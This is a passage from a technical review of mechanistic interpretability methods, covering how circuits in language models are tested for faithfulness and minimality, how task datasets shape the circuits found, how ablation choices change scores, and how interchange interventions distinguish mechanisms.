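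### Testing sameness statistically

A score such as 87% has no natural threshold, so Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues used statistical tests instead in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, also from 2024. Their task score measures how well a model or circuit does on a prompt. They measured faithfulness by taking the distance between the model's and the circuit's task scores on each prompt, then averaging across prompts. They tested six published circuits. Two came from small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the true circuit was available. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models.

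The equivalence test checks whether the circuit outperforms the model on about half of random prompts, within 10 percentage points. All four discovered circuits failed. The IOI circuit beat the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did so on 3% to 10%. A circuit's average performance can therefore be close to the model's even when the circuit consistently does worse.

However, the test result depends only on which of the two does better, not on the size of the gap. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.001 below the model's would fail, while one that was 3 too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the other half would pass. Passing is also weak evidence because a test with too few prompts may miss a real difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often theirs did.

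The published circuits did better when compared with random circuits. The IOI circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so chance does not explain their scores. A later toolkit by Seth and colleagues also compares each circuit with random subgraphs of the same size. This is one of six checks that the toolkit reports instead of a single number.

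### Minimal for the wrong reason

The notion of equivalence also determines which components a circuit needs. A component is unnecessary if removing it gives an output that still counts as the same, and a circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary components. Shi and colleagues found that they could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, and about half from the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

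A circuit can pass a test of minimality merely because a researcher has drawn its graph in finer detail. Niels and Iván, two participants in a 2023–24 research training programme, showed this for the definition Wang and colleagues used. By that definition, a circuit is minimal if, for each node, removing it along with some (possibly empty) set of other nodes changes performance much more than removing that set alone.

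In their example, node A does the whole task. Two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the network adds all three outputs. The constants cancel, so A alone performs perfectly. Suppose a researcher draws the two constant nodes as a single node, O, which outputs 0. Setting O to zero changes nothing, whether or not A is present, so O is unnecessary and the full circuit is not minimal. If the researcher draws the constant nodes separately, setting either one to zero leaves the other uncancelled and ruins the output. All three nodes then count as necessary, so the full circuit is minimal even though the computation is the same.

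A finer graph offers more parts to remove, but the definition covers removing only one node at a time, and the two constants are dispensable only as a pair. Niels and Iván conclude that a test of minimality should consider removing every subset of nodes. That quickly becomes impractical, because a circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Shi and colleagues' test removes one edge at a time, so it would also count both halves of a cancelling pair as necessary. Anyone claiming that a circuit is minimal therefore has to state how finely its graph is drawn, whether the test removed parts singly or in groups, and how much change in the output the test allowed.

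## Which inputs stand for the task

Comparing a circuit with a model requires inputs to run both on. "Addition" is a human concept that doesn't come with a list of prompts, so researchers have to build a dataset to represent it. The dataset affects which circuit they find, how well that circuit scores, and what a proof about it covers.

### From a concept to a set of prompts

People use the word "task" for four different things.

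- The concept is what the name means to a person, such as adding numbers of any size in any notation.
- The prompt generator is a procedure that produces examples, such as filling in "a + b =" with random numbers. It also determines how often each kind of prompt occurs.
- The sample is the set of prompts that a researcher draws from the generator and runs.
- The declared domain is the exact set of prompts that a proof covers. It has no frequencies, because the statement must hold for every member.

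For addition, Rai and colleagues used prompts such as "10 + 50 =", in which every number is a single token. They drew 600 of these prompts to find a circuit. With non-negative whole numbers and sums of at most 999, this format allows 500,500 prompts. A declared domain could include them all, and a computer could run each one. The domain would still omit larger numbers and questions such as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?"

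Two researchers can also study "the same task" with different prompt generators. For indirect object identification (IOI), Wang and colleagues used templates, names, places and 20 objects that allow up to about 119 million prompts. The generator in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) has only eight objects: ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack.

A generator can contain regularities that the concept lacks. In the standard IOI prompts, the recipient's name always occurs once and the giver's name twice, so discarding the repeated name gives the right answer. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) breaks this pattern by adding a sentence about the recipient. John and Mary go to the store, Mary is happy, and then John gives away the drink. A person would still answer "Mary", but both names now occur twice, so the rule would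 discard both. On similar prompts, Rai and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's accuracy fell from about 99% to 68%. A proof covering every standard prompt could not establish whether a circuit names the recipient or the person mentioned once, because both rules give the same answer on all of those prompts.

How often each kind of input appears also matters. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses 60,000 IOI prompts, and the model ranks the wrong name higher on only 640 of them. A circuit that always ranked the right name higher would agree with the model on 98.9% of these prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

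### One circuit for two tasks

Many circuit-finding methods score every edge on every prompt, average the scores, and keep the edges with the highest averages. They return one circuit even if the model processes different prompts in different ways. To see what happens in that case, Rai and colleagues combined addition with entity binding, in which the model must recall what a container holds. For example, if a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, the model must name the contents of box D.

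They looked for circuits with 5% of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B, using prompts from one task, from the other, or an equal mix of both. They then measured normalized faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

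Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Its edges suggest that it combines two mechanisms, though its scores do not. Of these edges, 28% are shared with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 2% with neither.

Averaging edge scores over a mixed dataset can produce a circuit that combines the common mechanisms and loses the rare ones. Suppose an edge scores 0.8 on addition prompts and 0 on entity-binding prompts. Its average over an equal mixture is 0.4, which is still high if most edges score near zero. If only 2% of the prompts were addition prompts, the average would be 0.016, and the edge might be left out of the circuit.

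Mixing doesn't always have this effect. When Rai and colleagues used a cruder method of scoring edges, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. They conclude only that a high score cannot rule out a mixture.

### Variants of the same task

The more important test is whether circuits transfer within a task, since few people would call addition and entity binding one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. They compared variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of people, the word order, or whether the people were identified by names or letters. For each pair, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer from variant A to variant B as a failure if A's circuit scored lower on B than B's own circuit by more than a margin for noise. They set the margin by repeatedly resampling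 the test prompts, and the median margin was 5.6 percentage points.

The table shows how many of the 136 pairs, across three models, transferred in both directions, one direction or neither. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names.

| Task | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
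| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. One of its largest failures comes from Qwen2.5 7B, on prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes. On questions about the eighth box, the circuit found on first-box questions scored 0.27, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. The first-box circuit's score fell from 0.80 on its own prompts to 0.27, according to the full results, although Rai and colleagues describe a fall from 0.93. The eighth-box circuit transferred to first-box questions without a shortfall.

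When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one variant's mechanism may include everything the other needs, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Three of these come from replacing names with labels such as "Person X", which caused failures in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit, and the circuit for labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Other cases are marginal. In Qwen, the eighth-box circuit scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit. This shortfall of 5.9 points was just over the 5.3-point margin.

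The test also treats only low scores as failures. A Qwen circuit found on lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, which counts as a successful transfer even though a circuit that matched the model would score 1.

Even the standard IOI prompts may involve more than one mechanism. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt that the model gets right. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fall into two clear clusters, depending on whether the recipient or the giver is named first. Wang and colleagues used prompts with both orders, so their single circuit may combine the two.

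### Grouping the prompts first

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they score every edge and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress these sets into 20 numbers per prompt, use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers, and find one circuit for each group. They don't give the algorithm the task or variant that each prompt came from.

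In all three models, when the dataset mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The results were weaker within tasks. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the groups mostly matched the variants, but only four pairs gave circuits that clearly worked on different variants. Random groups produced some boundary between the variants in two of the seven. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

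The within-task results also depended on giving the algorithm the number of variants. When it set the number of groups itself, it typically found ten in datasets with only two or three variants. Someone must then work out what the prompts in each group have in common and how to assign a new prompt to a group. A deeper problem is that the method groups prompts by which edges score highly, and two prompts can have different high-scoring edges even if the model does the same computation on both.

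### Different edges, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more words, and the first five again, after which the model must produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four pools, matched for length and ordered from rarer to more common, and from a fifth that combined the four in their natural proportions. They found one circuit for each of three samples per pool in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. Their method tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a set amount.

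The circuits looked specialised when compared by their edges. In every model, circuits from the same pool overlapped more than circuits from different pools. But the difference in overlap was only 0.013 to 0.032, and repeated runs on one pool also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges found for a pool appeared in all three of its circuits.

To test what the differing edges do, the researchers started with the core of edges that all five pools shared, added the edges found for only one pool, and measured accuracy on every pool. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own pool and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. The lowest ratio was 81%, in the smallest model. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least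 three pools recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave ratios between 94% and 99%.

These results would mean little if the procedure could not detect different mechanisms, so Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained small transformers on prompts whose first token determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall relied on MLPs. Edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different routes had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same route. The procedure can therefore detect a large, deliberately built difference, but it might miss a subtle one in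 an ordinary language model.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another pool. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in two of these models. At that point, the stream may already contain the answer, however the model computed it.

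Transfer was sometimes asymmetric. In the largest model, circuits from the two pools of rarer words were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. If they are right, one-way transfer can occur without a difference in mechanism, which makes the 86 one-way pairs in the other study hard to interpret.

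### What would separate the two readings

Both studies may be right about their own cases. Changing how common the words are does not change the rule for copying them, but asking about a different box or replacing names with letters may require the model to use different information.

Overlap between circuits cannot show which inputs stand for the task. In the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. Circuits from different pools in the largest Pythia model had an average overlap of 0.37, yet they mostly worked on each other's prompts. A circuit's failure on another pool's prompts is useful evidence if the failure has no simpler explanation.

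One simpler explanation is chance variation in which circuit the search finds. Rai and colleagues' noise margin covers variation in the test prompts, but not the possibility that new discovery prompts might produce a different circuit. When they split one variant's prompts in half and found a circuit on each half, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58. Repeating the search several times for each variant would show whether circuits from the same variant also fall short on each other's prompts.

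Alternatively, a circuit limited to 5% of the edges may lack some that would help on both variants. Makou and colleagues' test could check this on the seven pairs by starting with the edges that both circuits share and adding those found only for the eighth box. If this improves answers about both boxes, the missing edges were useful in general, but if it improves answers only about the eighth, the case for a separate mechanism is much stronger.

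Ablating those same edges in the full model would be a complementary test. If the edges belong to a separate mechanism, performance should drop mainly on questions about the eighth box. No drop would be less informative, since other components might take over, as the backup name movers do in IOI.

Whether a model appears to use one circuit for a task or a different one for almost every prompt also depends on the size of the nodes. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each prompt, made of the top 10% of nodes, and then identified the nodes that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. These recurring nodes made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the nodes were heads and whole MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons.

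### Average and worst-case performance

A circuit can do well on average and still fail on a group of prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from their models. The circuits' tasks were IOI, choosing a later year, and completing the documentation of a Python function. For each task, they sampled a million pairs, each with a prompt and a corrupted prompt matched as in the original studies, and measured the KL divergence from model to circuit.

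| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

In one of the worst IOI prompts, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives away a necklace. The model's top token was "Stephen", but the circuit's was "Jacob", at almost 700 times the probability of its next most likely token. The corrupted prompt that supplied the ablated activations also contained the name Jacob, so the ablation may be partly responsible.

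The ten worst IOI prompts listed for this test all used the same template, and seven involved a kiss or a necklace, two of the eight possible objects. The researchers suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the gift is romantic. If so, the worst prompts are evidence of a mechanism that the average had hidden. The later-year circuit had no comparable failures, so a circuit's worst-case performance is not always much worse than its average.

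The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst prompt in a sample, and it could be worse because the sample may not include it.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a circuit matches the model's decision on every one of n independent prompts. If its true failure rate is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)^n. The largest failure rate that would still give a clean test at least 5% of the time satisfies

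(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 256 prompts this is 1.2%, and for 1,000 it is 0.3%. The same reasoning underlies a result that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved for divergences: the largest of 59 independent measurements is at least as high as the true 95th percentile, with 95% confidence, since 0.95^59 is about 0.05.

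A small failure rate can still leave many failures. A test with no failures on 100,000 prompts bounds the failure rate at 0.003%, but in a domain of 119 million equally likely prompts, that allows about 3,600 failures. The bound is also much weaker for rare kinds of prompt. In the data from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, the model errs on about 1.1% of prompts, so a random sample of 256 would contain about three errors. Even if the circuit reproduced all three, its failure rate on prompts where the model errs could be as high as 63%.

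The bound holds only if the researcher finalizes the circuit before testing it. Repairing the circuit after each failure and retesting it on the same prompts will eventually produce a clean result, but that result is weak evidence about new prompts. The prompts must also be independent. In their main experiment, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts to make a million pairs, but they counted these as only 1,000 independent samples when calculating confidence. Treating all the pairs as independent would have made a bound of this kind a thousand times too tight.

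An exhaustive claim, established by a proof or by running every prompt, has none of this uncertainty. If the circuit and the model make the same decision on every prompt in the declared domain, they agree 100% of the time, however often each prompt occurs. But the guarantee covers only that domain. For someone interested in ordinary Python code, a test that finds no disagreements on 256 prompts drawn at random from real files may be more useful than a proof about every prompt that one template can produce.

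A single counterexample refutes an exhaustive claim, however rare the prompt. The researcher can then repair the circuit, report the exception, or remove the prompt from the domain. Removing the prompt can make the theorem true without changing the circuit, as leaving out apostrophes did for the toy quote-closing circuit. Readers therefore need to know what the researcher excluded and why.

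## How switching off the rest of the model changes the task

The values that replace the ablated activations affect both how well a circuit scores and which components belong to it.

### Four kinds of replacement

Researchers mostly choose among four replacements.

- Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros.
- Noise ablation adds random numbers to the vectors for the prompt's tokens and uses the activations that result.
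- Mean ablation uses the average activation over a set of reference prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the activation from one reference prompt.

Suppose a head outputs 5 when the answer is "Mary" and 1 when it is "John". We can split each output into a constant 3, which makes names in general more likely, and 2 or −2, which distinguishes the two names. The head outputs 0 on text that doesn't call for a name.

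| Replacement | Value | Information that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None |
| Mean over prompts that call for either name equally often | 3 | A name comes next |
| Resample from a "John" prompt | 1 | A name comes next, and it is "John" |
| Mean over ordinary text, 1% of which calls for a name | 0.03 | Almost none |

The reference prompts help define the task, because mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across them and keep what they share. If every reference prompt calls for a name, the ablated components still indicate that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to determine which one.

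Wang and colleagues take their replacement activations from three-name prompts, which favour neither candidate. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) instead swaps the two names, so the replacement activations carry evidence for the wrong name, which the circuit has to outweigh. Gao and colleagues average activations over the general training data, which removes much more of the context that a task's prompts share.

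Setting activations to zero requires no reference prompts, but zero does not necessarily represent "no information" in a trained network. Both zeros and noise can give later components inputs unlike any they received in training. The output may then be wrong because the ablation disrupted the circuit, even if the circuit contains everything required for the task.

### Six choices in every test

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices, of which the replacement value is only one.

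| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, or other units |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Value | Zero, noise, mean or resample |
| Token positions | All positions, or only specified ones |
| Direction | Corrupted activations in a clean run, or clean activations in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

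They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes it for only one of them. Ablating whole paths is even more precise, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is often impractical.

The last two choices determine what a good result looks like. If researchers run a clean prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, a good circuit maintains performance. If they run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations, a good circuit recovers performance. Both tests compare the output with the full model's, but in the second, the restored activations can also affect the output through edges outside the circuit, so some of the recovered performance may come from components that the circuit leaves out.

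### What happened to the 87%

Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating nodes, keeping each of the circuit's heads only at the token positions where they thought it mattered. Their hypothesis also specified which heads send information to which others, but a node test keeps every connection between the retained heads, including those the hypothesis leaves out.

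When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. The median was well over 100% when they ablated edges at specific token positions, the version closest to the original hypothesis. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position instead of only the specified ones also lowered the scores. Across these settings, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one, to above 100%.

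The circuit also scored consistently higher on prompts that named the giver first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John", than on prompts that named the recipient first. Scores rose with the number of three-name prompts in the average, possibly because an average over only a few prompts still contains some information about particular names.

Even with all six choices fixed, the score varied greatly from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the scores spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues therefore urged researchers to report worst cases as well as averages.

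They found similar problems with two other circuits. One, in a small attention-only model, completes the documentation of a Python function. When they ablated edges, this circuit scored much higher with mean ablation than with resample ablation. Its score fell when they restricted it to its specified token positions, which suggests that it does substantial work at other positions.

The other circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Mean-ablating the entire model left an accuracy of about 33%, the level expected from guessing. Resample-ablating it gave 0%, because the reference prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% when the rest of the model was resample-ablated. This doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, since they were looking only for where the model recalls the fact.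 The two ablations set different tasks. Under mean ablation, the circuit must produce an answer when the rest of the model gives no evidence for any sport, while under resample ablation it must overcome evidence for a particular wrong one.

### An edge that belongs to one circuit but not the other

These results don't rule out a single correct circuit that some ablations measure badly. To examine this possibility, Miller and colleagues used two tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from short programs, so they knew the computation in advance.

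One of them, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of x's so far. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. The computation has three steps.

1. An MLP marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0.
2. An attention head averages the marks from the start of the sequence to the current position.
3. The head sends the average to the output.

The head gets the marks through an edge from the MLP. It also has an edge directly from the input, which carries both the letter and its position. The head uses only the position, which it needs to average over the right part of the sequence.

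Suppose we resample this second edge using the input z, w, w, y, x. The letter at the third position changes from z to w, but the position is still third. The head receives the same positional information at every step, so the output doesn't change and the edge is unnecessary. If we instead replace the edge's activation with zeros, the head loses the positional information and can no longer select the right marks, so the edge is necessary. The model and the inputs are the same in both cases, but the minimal circuit has one more edge under zero ablation.

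Mean ablation could keep information about position or remove it, depending on how the average is taken. Wang and colleagues averaged separately at each position, which keeps the information. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) pools its averages across positions, which removes it.

The ambiguity had already affected a benchmark. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on these compiled models, and none fully recovered the "true" circuits. The true circuits consisted of the edges needed under zero ablation, but all three methods used or approximated resample ablation, and two of them ablated nodes instead of edges. Miller and colleagues changed those two methods to work on edges and redefined the true circuits as the edges needed under resample ablation. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly, so the mismatches had caused the earlier failures.

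Miller and colleagues concluded that a set of prompts alone does not define an optimal circuit. For X-Proportion, researchers have to decide whether working out the position is part of the task. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism for determining that a name comes next, and mean ablation if that information may come from the context.

Even a fixed ablation may not identify a single circuit, since repeated runs by Makou and colleagues gave different ones.

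### Whether one ablation is better justified

A critic could reply that ablation is meant to measure what a model loses without a component, and that some replacements do this better than others. Li and Janson develop this position in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, arguing that ablating a component can harm performance in two ways. It can remove information about the prompt that later components need (deletion), or it can insert misleading information or a value that conflicts with the rest of the activations (spoofing). Only the harm from deletion shows that the component's information mattered.

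Suppose an activation is 2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the rest, and later components use only its absolute value. Its mean is 0, so mean ablation changes the value they use from 2 to 0 and makes the activation seem important. Replacing it with a constant 2 changes nothing, which shows that the model doesn't use the sign.

Optimal ablation searches for such a constant:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M_A(x, a), M(x)) over the task's prompts

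Here M_A(x, a) is the model's output on prompt x with component A's activation set to a, and L measures how far this output is from the full model's. Li and Janson use KL divergence for L in their circuit experiments.

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, a*. Let g(a) be the average loss when the replacement is a, so that a* is the value that minimizes g. If a method draws its replacement at random, without regard to the prompt, its expected loss is a weighted average of g(a) over the values it may draw, which cannot be lower than g(a*). Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so the same bound applies to them.

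Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs one at a time on IOI. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 89% of that under counterfactual ablation. In their usage, resample ablation takes an activation from another ordinary IOI prompt, while counterfactual ablation takes it from a version of the same prompt with unrelated names.

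Among the best circuits found under each ablation, those with 1,000 edges had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, and 62% lower than under mean ablation. Much of the damage in earlier tests may therefore have come from spoofing.

Li and Janson also argue that optimal ablation is a better test of whole circuits, but this argument is less secure. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss than the published IOI circuit. Under the other methods, optimized circuits with fewer edges had 84–85% lower loss. Li and Janson take the smaller difference as support for their method because the published circuit came from a careful study of the model. But they assume that the published circuit has roughly the right components, which is part of what these tests are supposed to establish.

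Optimal ablation also requires choosing prompts and a loss function, and the fitted constants depend on both. If every prompt calls for a name, a fitted constant can supply that fact, just as a mean can. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues fits the constants using a language-modelling loss on the task dataset, while Li and Janson compare the ablated output with the full model's predictions. These targets can differ when the model makes mistakes.

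Researchers also have to choose whether to replace a component's output with the same constant at every token position. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* fits one constant per component and uses it at every position. In X-Proportion, this constant would remove the positional information, so the disputed edge would belong to the circuit. A separate constant for each position could preserve that information and make the edge unnecessary. Optimal ablation gives a principled measure of the least damage caused by removing a component's information, but researchers still have to decide which information counts as background.

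### Retests from 2025 and 2026

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* scores the same circuits under three ablations. The table gives the normalized faithfulness of six of them.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published, 26 heads | 95.6% | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| IOI, 402 edges | 116.7% | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| IOI, 6,498 edges | 98.7% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Python documentation, published, 8 heads | 101.7% | 76.5% | 99.8% |
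| Python documentation, 129 edges | 72.9% | 91.8% | 100.6% |
| Python documentation, 500 edges | 65.1% | 84.2% | 104.3% |

All three IOI circuits score higher under mean ablation than under resample ablation, as in the 2024 results, but two of the documentation circuits score lower. The ranking of circuits can also change. The published documentation circuit scores far above the 500-edge one under mean ablation but below it under resample ablation. No fixed correction could therefore convert scores from one ablation to another.

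A good score under optimal ablation also doesn't mean that a circuit reproduces the model's decisions. Under this method, which fits the constants to the model's average output, the published IOI circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on almost every prompt the model gets right, but on only 10.0% of those it gets wrong. With resample ablation, it agrees on 91.2% of the correct prompts and 40.6% of the errors.

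The choice between nodes and edges also matters, though its effect can go in either direction. Makou and colleagues tested the edges that were common to their copying circuits for words of different frequencies. One test kept only those edges, and the other kept every outgoing edge of each component that contributed at least one of them. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher in the second test, depending on the model. For the IOI circuit, by contrast, testing nodes had given lower scores than testing edges.

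Makou and colleagues' results also show how hard it can be to interpret a change of ablation. Under resample ablation, edges found for one group of words helped slightly more on that group than on the others. The researchers attribute this advantage to the ablation, because it largely vanished under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. But under zero ablation, the three largest models performed so badly that the added edges barely helped on any group. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger (5 to 7 percentage points, compared with 2 to 3 under resample ablation), so its lack of significance is weak evidence that it was an artefact.

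Other findings have changed little with the ablation method. Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy fell when they ablated circuits of heads and MLPs, and the drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a ranking of backup heads for IOI stayed much the same under zero, mean, resample and noise replacements. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating the relevant heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every prompt, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or an activation specific to the prompt.

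These stable results come from removing selected components while the rest of the model keeps running, whereas most of the unstable ones come from keeping a small circuit and replacing everything else. *Circuit Condensation* suggests that sensitivity to the ablation method increases with the number of ablated edges. Its documentation circuits, found with resample ablation, score 0.00 under mean ablation in two models but 0.92 in a third. In the IOI results above, the circuit with 6,498 edges, about a fifth of the graph, also varies less than the two smaller ones. The pattern is plausible because each replacement is another opportunity for spoofing, but removal tests may also agree because the damage is already too severe for any replacement to make it much worse.

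The two kinds of test can also give different results about which components matter. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of heads in a Llama model outscored the proposed circuit on several languages when each was tested with all other heads set to zero. Yet removing the comparison set hurt performance much less than removing the circuit. Zeroing the other heads may have helped by removing some that interfered with the task.

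Some researchers have changed their practice in response to Miller and colleagues. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) restores activations only at the token positions that each edge specifies. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same heads by removing them and by patching in both directions, and reports how much the effect changes. *Circuit Condensation* uses the same ablation for all its comparisons and does not claim that its circuits would work with all other activity set to zero.

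Some of the six choices follow from the hypothesis. Miller and colleagues recommend testing edges if the circuit is specified by edges, and testing at particular token positions if it is specified at those positions. The replacement value depends on which information the circuit may receive from outside.

A theorem about a circuit also has to specify what replaces the outputs of the switched-off parts, either as fixed values or as a range. Somani's theorem uses zeros, so the circuit has to supply even the information that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation uses averages, which become constants in the solver's equations, so the theorem is about the circuit together with those constants.

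## When two mechanisms count as the same

A circuit can match a reference program on every input in a declared domain and still reach its answers by different steps. The claim "this circuit closes quotation marks correctly" describes only the circuit's outputs. The claim "this circuit finds the open mark and copies its type" also describes the steps in between, so matching outputs are not enough to establish it.

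### One function, two programs

Exclusive or (XOR) returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two short programs compute it.

- The OR-AND program computes p = (A or B) and q = (A and B), then returns 1 if p is 1 and q is 0.
- The two-case program computes r = (A and not B) and s = (B and not A), then returns 1 if either of them is 1.

| Inputs A, B | p | q | r | s | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
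| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing outputs can't distinguish these programs, but changing an intermediate value can. Suppose we run both on 0, 0 and replace one intermediate value with the value it has on 1, 1. In the OR-AND program, replacing p changes it from 0 to 1 while q stays 0, so the output changes to 1. In the two-case program, r and s are 0 on both 0, 0 and 1, 1, so replacing either one has no effect.

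### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention applies this test to a network. Researchers run the network on a base input and replace some of its activations with those from a source input. This is the same operation as resample ablation, but here the researchers use a program to predict what the output should become. To do this, they need an alignment, which matches each variable of the program to activations in the network.

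A small network with two hidden neurons can serve as an example:

h₁ = max(0, A + B), h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

It outputs 1 if y is above 0.5, so it computes XOR. We align p with h₁ and q with h₂, and read any positive activation as 1. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, an interchange of p works as follows.

1. On the source input, h₁ is 2.
2. On the base input, both neurons are 0. We replace h₁ with 2 and leave h₂ alone.
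3. The network computes y = 2 − 0 = 2, so it answers 1.
4. The program takes p = 1 from the source and q = 0 from the base, so it also answers 1.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the program agree after the replacement. Four inputs give 16 pairs, and the OR-AND program scores 16 out of 16 for both p and q. Aligning r from the two-case program with h₁ gives 10 out of 16. No other way of reading the hidden layer would make the two-case program fit perfectly, because the inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 produce identical hidden activations. Exchanging any part of those activations leaves the network's answer at 1, but the two-case program answers 0 when it runs on 1, 0 and takes r from 0, 1.

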